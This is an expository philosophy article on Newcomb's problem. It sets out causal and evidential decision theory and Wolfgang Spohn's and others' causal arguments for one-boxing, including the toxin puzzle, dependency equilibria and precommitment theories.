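# Causal arguments for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem: Wolfgang Spohn and others

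## Why causal decision theory normally takes both boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It brings two accounts of rational choice into conflict. Evidential decision theory values an option by how good the news of its choice would be, while causal decision theory values it by what it would cause. Most philosophers who hold the causal view, the orthodox causalists, think that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both of the boxes in front of her. A few accept the causal principle but take one box. Wolfgang Spohn, who changed his mind after decades as a two-boxer, has developed that position in the most detail.

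The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor examined her and predicted her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is usually right, and the agent knows all of this.

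| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events matters. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) has the agent pass through an examination room, after which the predictor fills the boxes for good. She then enters a second room, where she has ample time to think, but nothing she thinks there can affect the prediction because it has already been made. If she had done her thinking before the boxes were filled, it might have influenced the prediction, and the two theories might no longer have disagreed. Neal also excludes a predictor who literally sees the future.

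Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. But dominance reasoning is not always safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes their chances. Evidentialists and causalists agree that the columns of such a table must be independent of the acts, but they disagree about the kind of independence required. As the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, evidentialists require probabilistic independence and causalists require causal independence. The predictor's two possible forecasts are causally independent of what the agent does now, but far from probabilistically independent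 of it.

### The two calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The evidential calculation weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

At 90% accuracy, one-boxing is ahead by almost $800,000. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing leads whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Nozick doubted that so weak a predictor would sway anyone, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong about how people would respond, and points out that later writers have often set the accuracy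 at 90% and still found the problem gripping.

The causal calculation uses one number where the evidential calculation used two. Let p be the agent's credence, her degree of belief, that the million is in the opaque box. Her act has no influence on whether it is there, so p is the same in both lines:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the opaque box contains the million. An agent who is sure that she will two-box, and who trusts the predictor's record, will put p at 0.1. She then values two-boxing at $101,000, as an evidentialist does. But the evidentialist values one-boxing at $900,000, because people who one-box usually find the million. She values it at only $100,000, because she thinks the opaque box is probably empty and that leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't change its contents.

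### Lewis's formula

David Lewis gave the causal calculation a general form in a paper of 1981. He objected to the evidential theory, as the reprint Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, has it, that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His own theory rests on the notion of a dependency hypothesis: a complete proposition about how what the agent cares about depends causally on her present acts. In simple cases, as Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out, such a hypothesis is a list of conditionals, one for each option, each giving what would happen if she took that option. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so she spreads her credence over them. The value of an act A is then

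U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K),

where the sum runs over every dependency hypothesis K, P(K) is her credence in K, and V(A & K) is how much she values doing A if K is true.

In Newcomb's problem, she divides all her credence between two dependency hypotheses. Under the first, Full, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under the second, Empty, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 under each hypothesis, and since her credences in the two sum to one, it adds $1,000 overall.

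The formula differs from the evidential one only in using P(K), her unconditional credence in the hypothesis, rather than her credence in it given what she does. Replacing P(K) with her credence in K given A would again give $900,000 and $101,000. Neal quotes Lewis's insistence that it is "essential" to use the unconditional credences.

It also matters which propositions count as dependency hypotheses. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show that one can redraw the payoff table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Neither act dominates in this table, and one-boxing looks plainly better if the first column has a probability of 0.9. But these columns are not dependency hypotheses, because the agent's act helps to settle which one she is in. If the million is in the box, for example, taking one box makes the predictor correct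 and taking both makes the predictor mistaken. Lewis's formula therefore gives the columns no weight of their own.

The result does not depend on Lewis's particular formula. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Brian Skyrms also produced versions of causal decision theory, some of which use credences in conditionals where Lewis uses dependency hypotheses. All of these versions favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist cannot justify taking one box just by replacing Lewis's formula with one of the others.

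Another argument for two-boxing needs no formula. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* imagines that the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The agent therefore knows the advice in advance, and it seems perverse to ignore it merely because the friend does not exist. An evidentialist can answer that the agent has to act on the information she has, and that on this information one-boxers do better. But he then has to recommend one-boxing while knowing that anyone who could see into the opaque box would advise against it.

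### The causal graph

The same reasoning can be shown in a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct causal influence. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition, meaning whatever the predictor picked up on in her character and habits of thought, to both the prediction and the act. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. The prediction and the act each have an arrow to the money she receives, since the prediction determines what is in the opaque box and the act determines whether she also gets the $1,000.

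The disposition is a common cause, a factor that influences two things and so makes them correlated, though neither causes the other. A medical case shows why causalists refuse to act on correlations of this kind. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who does not. The evidential value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining −2, so the evidential calculation favors giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a sign of a gene that one already has or lacks.

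Evidentialists reply that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it. Ellery Eells applied this reasoning to Newcomb's problem. He argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires knows the common cause of her act and the prediction, so her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and even the evidential calculation favors taking two boxes. The argument works only for agents who know themselves that well. Lewis objected that some agents do not, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too.

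Causalists who work with graphs deal with the common cause differently, by treating the act as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so removes the arrows that lead into it. If an intervention made the agent one-box, the arrow from her disposition to her act would disappear. Her act would then carry no information about her disposition or the prediction, and the probability of the million would not change. Wolfgang Schwarz spells out this consequence in discussing a proposal that Glymour and Meek make in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They hold that much of the quarrel between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced, because the former condition on the act and the latter on an intervention that produces it. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up their suggestion that interventions are the right way to understand causal decision theory.

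The proposal makes the calculation easy to follow, but it leaves open whether the agent's choice really is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system and has no essential connection with human action. The agent's choice in Newcomb's problem comes from her disposition, which is inside the system, and that is how the predictor can be right. So an orthodox causalist should not claim that the choice really is an intervention. It is more defensible to claim that the agent should evaluate her options as if it were one, holding fixed everything that her act does not influence, including her disposition.

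### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply by asking why, if two-boxers are so smart, they aren't rich. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get an average of $900,000, and people who take both get an average of $101,000. The agent wants only money, and she can see which group ends up with more of it.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had the chance of a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. Two-boxers are poorer, he wrote, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He borrowed Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behavior and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis preferred to call them "pre-rewarded", since the money was in place before they did anything irrational.

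*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports the reply with an analogy. Two buttons are labeled "dark" and "blonde", and whoever presses the one that matches her hair gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, yet a dark-haired person would be foolish to press it. The analogy shows that a group's average winnings do not by themselves justify doing what the group does. But it is a weaker objection to evidentialism than it looks, because people know their hair color, so a dark-haired evidentialist would also press "dark". In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know whether the predictor expected her to take one box or both, and her own choice is her best evidence about it.

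Lewis concluded that the dispute over whether riches indicate rationality was "a standoff". He asked whether one-boxers, too, must admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich, and concluded that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational according to evidential decision theory. Once the agent believes the announcement, making that choice becomes excellent news, so it is no longer irrational according to that theory, which contradicts the original supposition. An evidentialist can therefore consistently continue to treat foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality, while a causalist can consistently continue to deny that they are.

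Later writers have tried to answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer. *Poor one-boxers* describes a series of players who each receive money before facing a Newcomb problem, and suggests that the story at least comes close to a case Lewis thought impossible, in which two-boxers end up richer. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the symptom of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not the wealth she ends up with. On the causal view, a two-boxer creates $1,000 each time, while a one-boxer who finds the million has created none of it, because it was hers before she chose.

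### Where a causalist could change the calculation

The orthodox two-boxing result depends on both the causal principle and a particular description of the agent's situation. A causalist who wants to take one box can dispute that description in three places.

The graph places the agent's decision after the prediction, together with her act. But if a state of mind she was in before the predictor examined her settles her choice, then her decision can cause both the prediction and the act, as Spohn holds.

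The verdict also depends on what is being evaluated. Lewis's formula ranks the acts open to the agent now, after the opaque box has been filled or left empty. The same formula can favor one-boxing when applied to a commitment she makes before the predictor examines her, or to a general policy the predictor can detect, because these influence the prediction. Orthodox causalists grant that a disposition to one-box may be worth acquiring in advance, but deny that this makes the act of one-boxing rational.

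What causal decision theory recommends depends on what the agent believes her act can influence. The standard story rules out any influence on the prediction, so she divides all her credence between Full and Empty, the hypotheses that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing whichever choice she makes. Suppose she also gives some credence to a third hypothesis, that she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and only $1,000 by taking both. One-boxing gains her $999,000 if that hypothesis is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false, so one-boxing has the higher expected value on Lewis's formula once her credence in the hypothesis exceeds one in a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright take both boxes when they know that their choice doesn't affect the contents, but they would take only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out such an influence.

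## Spohn's argument that one decision causes both the prediction and the act

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 onward and long accepted the usual answer to "why ain'cha rich?", that an agent can do nothing about a predictor who rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he writes that this answer had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. He first presented his new argument in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), where he imagines facing the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day a two-boxer will take both boxes, and a good predictor will expect it. She therefore gains nothing by one-boxing the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. She ends up with $100,000, while someone who one-boxed every day could have had $100 million. Spohn found this absurd and went back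 to the single case to look for the mistake.

### The toxin puzzle

His argument is easiest to follow in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A fictional brain scanner, the cerebroscope, detects whether she has the intention, and the payment depends only on its reading. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. By noon the scanner has given its reading, so drinking can't affect the payment and would only make her ill. She can work this out tonight, so it is hard to see how she could honestly intend to drink.

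An ordinary causal graph of the puzzle has no arrow from drinking to the scanner's reading, so refusing the toxin dominates drinking it. But that graph has no node for the intention, which is what the scanner reads. Spohn adds a decision node, a variable for the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes an act, and keeps it distinct from the act. If the woman decides at noon, the reading comes before her decision and she should refuse the toxin. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and, the next day, the drinking. With a reliable scanner, deciding to drink is then worth $9,000 to her and deciding not to drink is worth nothing.

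Deciding, in this sense, includes resolving not to reopen the question. The graph shows the situation as the agent sees it, and Spohn argues that she can't see herself as deciding twice about one act, so if she expects to decide at noon, she has not decided tonight. She may still reconsider when noon comes. In a dialogue in the 2003 paper, a skeptic points out that she could then decide again and would be better off, and the defender of drinking replies, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." The defender grants that a person who refuses at noon is maximizing expected utility, given where she places the decision. The puzzle gives good reason to think that an intention can have effects which the intended act lacks. It is less clear that a rational person would still drink at noon, after those effects have occurred.

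### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

The predictor's success calls for a causal explanation. According to Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, two correlated things have a common cause if neither causes the other. Ellery Eells, whose defense of two-boxing relied on the agent's self-knowledge, accordingly drew a causal graph in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision alone influences the act. Once the agent knows her decision, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the decision "screens off" the act from the prediction. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000.

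Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph but proposes another graph, in which the decision itself is the common cause, with one arrow running to the act and another to the prediction. He prefers this graph because he thinks the agent should suppose that the predictor's method tracks how she makes decisions. She takes herself to be rational and explains her own acts that way, so a predictor who went by the shape of her nose could succeed only by luck.

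Suppose the predictor reads her decision correctly 90% of the time, and suppose she does what she has decided to do. Deciding on one box then has a causal value of $900,000, and deciding on both boxes has a causal value of $101,000. The arithmetic and figures are the same as in the evidential calculation for the acts, but 0.9 is now the probability that her decision would cause a matching prediction. Lewis's formula also gives this result if A stands for a decision and K for a hypothesis about what her decisions would cause.

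An orthodox causalist can accept Spohn's graph and still ask about the act separately from the decision. The table separates what the agent has decided from what she then does.

| | Then takes one box | Then takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Decided on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The orthodox causalist holds the agent's decision fixed and finds that taking both boxes adds $1,000. Spohn instead compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, since those are the cases in which she carries out her decision. He acknowledges that maximizing the expected utility of the decision can conflict with maximizing that of the act, and says that when they conflict, only maximizing the expected utility of the decision is rational. The top right cell pays the most, but he doesn't count it as an option, because an agent who plans to decide on one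 box and then take both has not decided on one box.

Spohn doesn't claim that every agent must adopt his graph, because the agent hasn't been told how the predictor works and Eells's graph might be right. This concession barely weakens his argument. If his graph is right, deciding on one box gains her $799,000, and if Eells's is right, it loses her $1,000, so a credence in Spohn's graph of more than one in 800 is enough to favor one-boxing. Uncertainty about the predictor therefore supports two-boxing only if the agent is nearly sure that her decision doesn't influence the prediction. The orthodox causalist does better to deny that the decision is what should be evaluated.

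### Three smoking stories

Spohn's figures match the evidential ones, so he uses three stories about smoking and cancer to show that he has not simply become an evidentialist. We can use the earlier values for all three: smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for others.

In the true story, smoking causes cancer. Smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, and everyone agrees that one should abstain.

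In the medical case described earlier, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The simple evidential calculation favors abstaining. But neither the desire nor the act of smoking causes cancer, so Spohn agrees with the orthodox causalists that a person with the desire should smoke. In his 2003 paper, he adds that nobody can redraw this case so that the decision causes the cancer, the way he redraws Newcomb's problem so that the decision causes the prediction.

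In the desire story, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. Wanting to smoke and doing so is worth −7, while not wanting to and not smoking is worth −2. Spohn concludes that a rational person should not have the desire and hence should not smoke. He presents this as a causal verdict because the desire causes the disease.

The desire story supports Spohn only if the smoker controls her desire. If she already has it, her cancer risk is 0.8 whatever she does, so smoking is worth −7 to her and abstaining −8, and she should smoke. People do not usually choose their cravings. They more plausibly control their decisions, so Newcomb's problem suits the argument better than smoking does. But the same difficulty arises there, because an agent who has already decided gains by taking both boxes, just as the smoker who already has the desire gains by smoking.

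### Removing the decision node

Spohn calls the full graph, which includes the decision, a reflexive decision model. He could have based his argument on this model alone, but he goes further because it seems to violate two principles he had long considered central to causal decision theory.

One principle is that the agent assigns no probabilities to the acts she is now choosing among. She forms an intention from her desires and her beliefs about the world. Any belief about what she will do comes from that intention, so it can't help her form the intention. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". The other principle is that acts have no causes in the model. It follows from the first, because an arrow into the act would bring with it a probability for the act given its cause. Together, the two principles imply that whatever the act does not influence is also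 probabilistically independent of it. This had been Spohn's own argument for two-boxing for more than twenty years.

In the reflexive model, the act has a cause and the agent has beliefs about what she will do. To recover the two principles, Spohn turns this model back into an ordinary one by a procedure he calls truncated reduction.

1. Delete the decision node. The act and the prediction are still correlated, because the decision caused both, and the smaller graph needs an arrow between them to reflect this.
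2. Draw that arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came earlier.
3. Cut every arrow that leads into the act. In this graph there are none left to cut, since the only one came from the decision.

In the remaining graph, the act has no causes, and arrows run from the act to the prediction and from both the act and the prediction to the money. The probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, so the ordinary rule of maximizing expected utility conditional on the act again favors one-boxing, with an expected $900,000 against $101,000 for two-boxing.

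In Newcomb's problem, Spohn takes the added arrow to mean that the act and the prediction have a common cause, and he describes it as a "shadow arrow". The arrow looks like backward causation, which he calls absurd. He relies on a theorem about removing a variable from a causal graph. An arrow from A to B in the smaller graph may mean that A causes B, or that the removed variable was a common cause of both. There is also a third possibility, which his procedure excludes.

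The direction of this arrow determines the outcome. The theorem as Spohn states it uses a rule on which an added arrow always runs from the earlier variable to the later one, which here would be from the prediction to the act. Step 3 would then cut the arrow, the act would carry no information about the prediction, and two-boxing would have the higher expected payoff by $1,000. Spohn acknowledges that he has modified the rule. He argues that if arrows always ran forward in time, the reduced model would keep the link between the act and the effects of the decision that come after the act, but lose the link with those that come before it, even though the decision causes both in the same way regardless of when they occur.

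Spohn is right that the time-respecting rule is arbitrary. Suppose a scanner records the agent's decision, she takes one box or both, and only then does a clerk pay in the million if the record shows a decision to one-box. The clerk never learns what she took. Under the time-respecting rule, the arrow from her act to the payment stays, and one-boxing is the better choice. When the prediction comes before the act, two-boxing is better. But her act doesn't influence the million in either case, and an orthodox causalist would take both boxes each time. The demand for equal treatment can therefore be met by dropping the arrow in both cases as well as by keeping it in both.

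Cutting the arrow from the decision to the act before deleting the decision node makes two-boxing win, whatever the order of events. The decision is then no longer a common cause, so deleting it adds no arrow. Treating the act as an intervention in the full graph gives this same result. Spohn's formal procedure gives one-boxing because he deletes the node before he cuts and points the added arrow from the act to the prediction. Both choices make sense for someone who already holds that the agent should evaluate the decision, but they give an orthodox causalist no reason to agree.

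### What the agent knows about her decision

Spohn adopts Eells's condition that an agent knows, when deciding, which decision situation she is in. One value of the decision node in the reflexive model therefore has probability 1. In the thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett also defends one-boxing on causal grounds, but observes that this condition leaves the other values of the node almost undescribed. A natural objection is that a variable with one certain value leaves the agent nothing to choose.

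Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. If the agent is certain that she has decided on one box, deciding on both has probability zero, so calculating the probability of a prediction given that decision would require dividing by zero. Spohn notes this in a footnote and points to standard solutions, such as replacing the zero with ever smaller positive probabilities.

The screening-off argument is a bigger problem for Spohn. In his graph, as in Eells's, the act gives the agent no evidence about the prediction once she knows her decision. If she knows that she has decided on one box, the top row of the table applies, and taking both is worth $901,000. Spohn avoids this by removing her certainty, and everything that follows from it, when he derives the ordinary model. This is partly reasonable, because an agent can't compare two decisions while treating one of them as settled. But it means that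 the one-boxing verdict comes from a model in which she sets aside something she knows.

It is also not obvious that she could have decided otherwise in the sense a choice requires. Spohn equates having decided on an act with having beliefs and desires under which that act is optimal. Someone who decided on both boxes would then have to differ from her in beliefs or desires, not just in the act chosen. The $900,000 and the $101,000 look more like the prospects of two people with different beliefs or desires than the values of two options open to one person. Barnett's own theory instead uses a policy node, whose values explicitly specify which act the agent is disposed to perform in the problem. He developed this theory independently and believes it is equivalent to Spohn's but more clearly explained.

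Spohn also admitted in 2012 that he did not know the right decision rule for reflexive models in general, and thought that nobody did. His 2025 paper *Reflective choice* proposes a rule for decision situations that change. His treatment of Newcomb's problem does not depend on that rule, because his model contains only one decision and one act.

### Whether this is still causal decision theory

Spohn insists that his account is causal. Every arrow in the reflexive model stands for ordinary causation, and he gives weight to a correlation only when the agent's own decision produces it. He also argues that two-boxing can't define the causal theory, since Eells, an evidentialist, endorsed two-boxing too.

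Whether Spohn is right depends on what counts as an option. If the options are decisions, his theory is fully causal, because he values each decision by what it would bring about. His theory is not fully causal if the options are acts, because the reduced model gives one-boxing a 0.9 chance of a million, though on his own account the act does nothing to produce the money. Lewis wrote his theory for an agent's present acts, so an orthodox causalist can fairly say that Spohn has applied the causal principle to something else. Spohn must also assume that the decision came before the prediction, even for an agent who first hears of the boxes after the prediction is made, and he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

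### Dependency equilibria

The 2003 paper had a larger aim, which was to show that cooperation can be rational in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

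Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player does as well as possible given what the other does. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to defect.

Spohn lets the players' acts be correlated. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of acts in which every act that a player performs with positive probability has the highest expected payoff conditional on that act. For Ann, this means that if a has positive probability and a′ is any alternative, then

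Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's acts b, and u is her payoff. The same must hold for Bob.

Suppose that both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Given either of Ann's acts, Bob does the same with probability 3/4. Her expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 if she cooperates and 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 if she defects. The game is symmetric, so Bob's two acts also have equal expected payoffs, and the distribution qualifies.

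Certain cooperation also qualifies, but the definition then needs a limit, because probabilities conditional on an act that never happens are undefined. Suppose both players defect with probability 1/100, each mismatch has probability 1/10,000, and otherwise both cooperate. Cooperating is then worth just under 2 to each player, and defecting about 1.02. As the probability of defection approaches zero, with mismatches always much rarer than joint defection, these values approach 2 and 1. More generally, Spohn proves that any pair of definite acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the result to games in which players are unsure of one another's situations.

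Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept permits cooperation but doesn't require it. The dependence between the players' acts also needs a causal explanation, since Ann's act can't cause Bob's while his causes hers. Spohn explains it by linking the two players' decisions, which he takes to be spread out in time so that each can influence the other. This is harder to believe of two prisoners in separate cells than of an agent and someone who has studied her. In his dialogue, the skeptic objects that either player could break the link and gain by defecting. The defender calls this "the hardest question of all" and falls back on the claim that the players may see their decisions as linked, and that cooperating is rational if they do.

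## Deciding before the prediction: commitments and policies

Spohn's graph supports one-boxing only if the agent decides before the prediction. Nobody asks her for an early decision in Newcomb's problem, as the scientist does in the toxin puzzle. She may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, and it is then natural to say that she decides after the prediction.

Spohn replies that a person can start deliberating late without deciding late. Perhaps she was "committed to one-box all along", and her deliberation only uncovers the commitment. Being rational would have been enough to settle her decision early, and the predictor would have noticed how consistently rational she is. Spohn concedes that this part of his account may be weak, but he defends it by comparing decisions with beliefs. Most people have long had a settled answer to whether polar bears live in Africa, even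 though they have never asked themselves the question.

The comparison with polar bears doesn't carry over well to Newcomb's problem. Almost everyone who thinks about polar bears in Africa gives the same answer at once, so we can reasonably say they believed it beforehand. Careful thinkers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and some of them change their minds. A predictor who examined Spohn in 1990 would have found a convinced two-boxer. If being rational is enough to commit someone to one-boxing, Spohn had that commitment throughout the years he argued for two-boxing, and it is hard to see how a predictor could have detected it.

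His strict notion of deciding makes the difficulty worse because it includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who has resolved to drink the toxin might meet this condition, but a person who has never heard of the boxes can't have refused to reconsider what to do about them. When she does hear of them, she considers the question for the first time.

### Whether the agent can still change her mind

Neal builds the opposite assumption into the problem. His participant may have thought about the boxes in advance, but in the second room she is free to think again and change her mind. "Free" has its ordinary sense here and doesn't require an undetermined choice. He objects that Spohn's position contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider and change their minds. Slezak proposed a predictor that detects decisions in the brain's electrical activity about 350 to 400 milliseconds before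 the person is aware of them. This would fit Spohn's graph, since the predictor would detect a decision already under way. Neal rejects the proposal because he thinks it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between prediction and choice.

James Joyce, a prominent defender of the causal theory, listed five conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Gallow reports the first two in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed. The agent is certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was previously in a brain state associated with that act, and she believes that the prediction correlates with that brain state. Neal matches the other three to conditions of his own. The predictor fills the boxes after examining her, and nothing changes their contents later. The predictor has a known accuracy, and nothing she knows while deliberating should change her estimate of it. Finally, she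 remains free to reconsider.

Joyce's first condition helps Spohn because it ties the agent's act to a state she was in before the prediction. She can still be free to reconsider, since a good predictor can foresee what she will finally choose. Neal's objection therefore shows only that what settled her choice in advance need not have been a decision. Spohn needs it to be a decision, because otherwise the agent can't treat it as one of her options.

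Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, give a similar argument for one-boxing in which the decision is an extended process, running from the predictor's interview to the choice at the boxes. They assume that the predictor's success is not just luck, so a causal chain must run from the agent's state at the interview to her final choice. For that choice to be rational, it must also cohere with her other beliefs and desires. Her psychology therefore links the choice to the contents of the opaque box, and they conclude that she should take one box.

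They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to skip it hits the ball badly, because the body can't perform the first half of the swing separately. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons that the follow-through comes too late to affect the ball. She therefore stops each swing at impact to spare her shoulder, and she keeps hitting bad shots.

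The golfer has good reason to plan a complete swing before she starts. But if she found, after a perfect strike, that she could stop without pain, she would have no reason to continue. The agent at the boxes is in the same position unless something prevents her from taking the second box. Coherence doesn't prevent it, because taking both boxes fits the beliefs of someone who accepts the causal argument. Viger and colleagues open their paper with a game show in which the two-boxer is a philosophy student whose choice is entirely in character.

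### The price of precommitment

An orthodox causalist has an ordinary causal reason to bind herself to one box if she can do so before the predictor examines her. Suppose a device would force her to take only the opaque box, and the predictor, still 90% accurate, took the device into account. With the device she can expect $900,000. Without it she knows that she will take both boxes, and she can expect $101,000. She should therefore pay up to $799,000 for the device. If the predictor is right with probability R, her highest price is

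(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the device can only cost her $1,000. An agent who has not bound herself should then take both boxes, and one who has bound herself would pay up to $1,000 to be released. Her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing new about what the boxes contain.

Orthodox causalists explain the reversal by distinguishing a rational disposition from a rational act. The disposition to one-box leads the predictor to put in the million, while the act itself gains nothing and loses $1,000. As Barnett describes Joyce's view, an agent at the boxes may wish she had a one-boxer's options, but she doesn't have them.

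Barnett discusses Derek Parfit's example of the same distinction without a predictor. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats and torture no longer move him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational even though the man then acts irrationally, for example by begging the robber to keep torturing him. Barnett answers that these acts are rational too, because they belong to the course of action with the best expected result.

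Even Barnett agrees that a person shouldn't always act as though she had made a sensible precommitment. In a case he developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did. If p is her credence that she preregistered, joining is worth $100p − $50, so she should join only if p is at least one half. Preregistering and then joining would have been the best plan, but that is no reason to join if she probably didn't preregister. Barnett says his theory gives the same answer, because her present policy about joining has no influence on whether she preregistered. In Newcomb's problem, he thinks the agent's policy did influence the prediction.

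Causalists have also blamed their losses on the lack of a binding device. Barnett attributes to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Christopher Meacham answered that the available acts help define a decision problem, so an agent with a binding device faces a different problem. His answer is sound, but a causalist doesn't need the principle, because she can accept that rational agents do worse when a predictor pays people for being disposed to one-box.

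### Theories that judge the act by an earlier plan

Several philosophers reject this outcome and hold that the agent should act on her earlier evaluation. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent resolves to follow the plan she sees is best, and later sticks to it even if another act would then bring about a better result. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the resolution to dropping an anchor when the plan looked best. An agent with advance warning of the prediction could resolve to take one box and then do so. In the usual story she has no warning and makes no resolution, so McClennen's theory, as Greene reads it, recommends taking both boxes. Spohn suggests that she was committed all along, which would supply the missing resolution.

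Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) needs no actual resolution. An agent should choose as she would have bound herself to choose, judged from her initial credences, which are roughly the degrees of belief she would have without any evidence. From that standpoint she ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w),

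where the sum runs over possible worlds w, u(w) is how much she values w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she adopts CS. Meacham leaves open whether this supposition is causal or evidential.

Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, the theory implies that one shouldn't smoke in the smoking-gene case. On the causal reading, the best strategy depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and an agent without evidence doesn't know whether it has. With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains her about $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs her $1,000 if it is past. She should therefore adopt that strategy only if her initial probability of being before the prediction is above about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that such a probability has any definite value.

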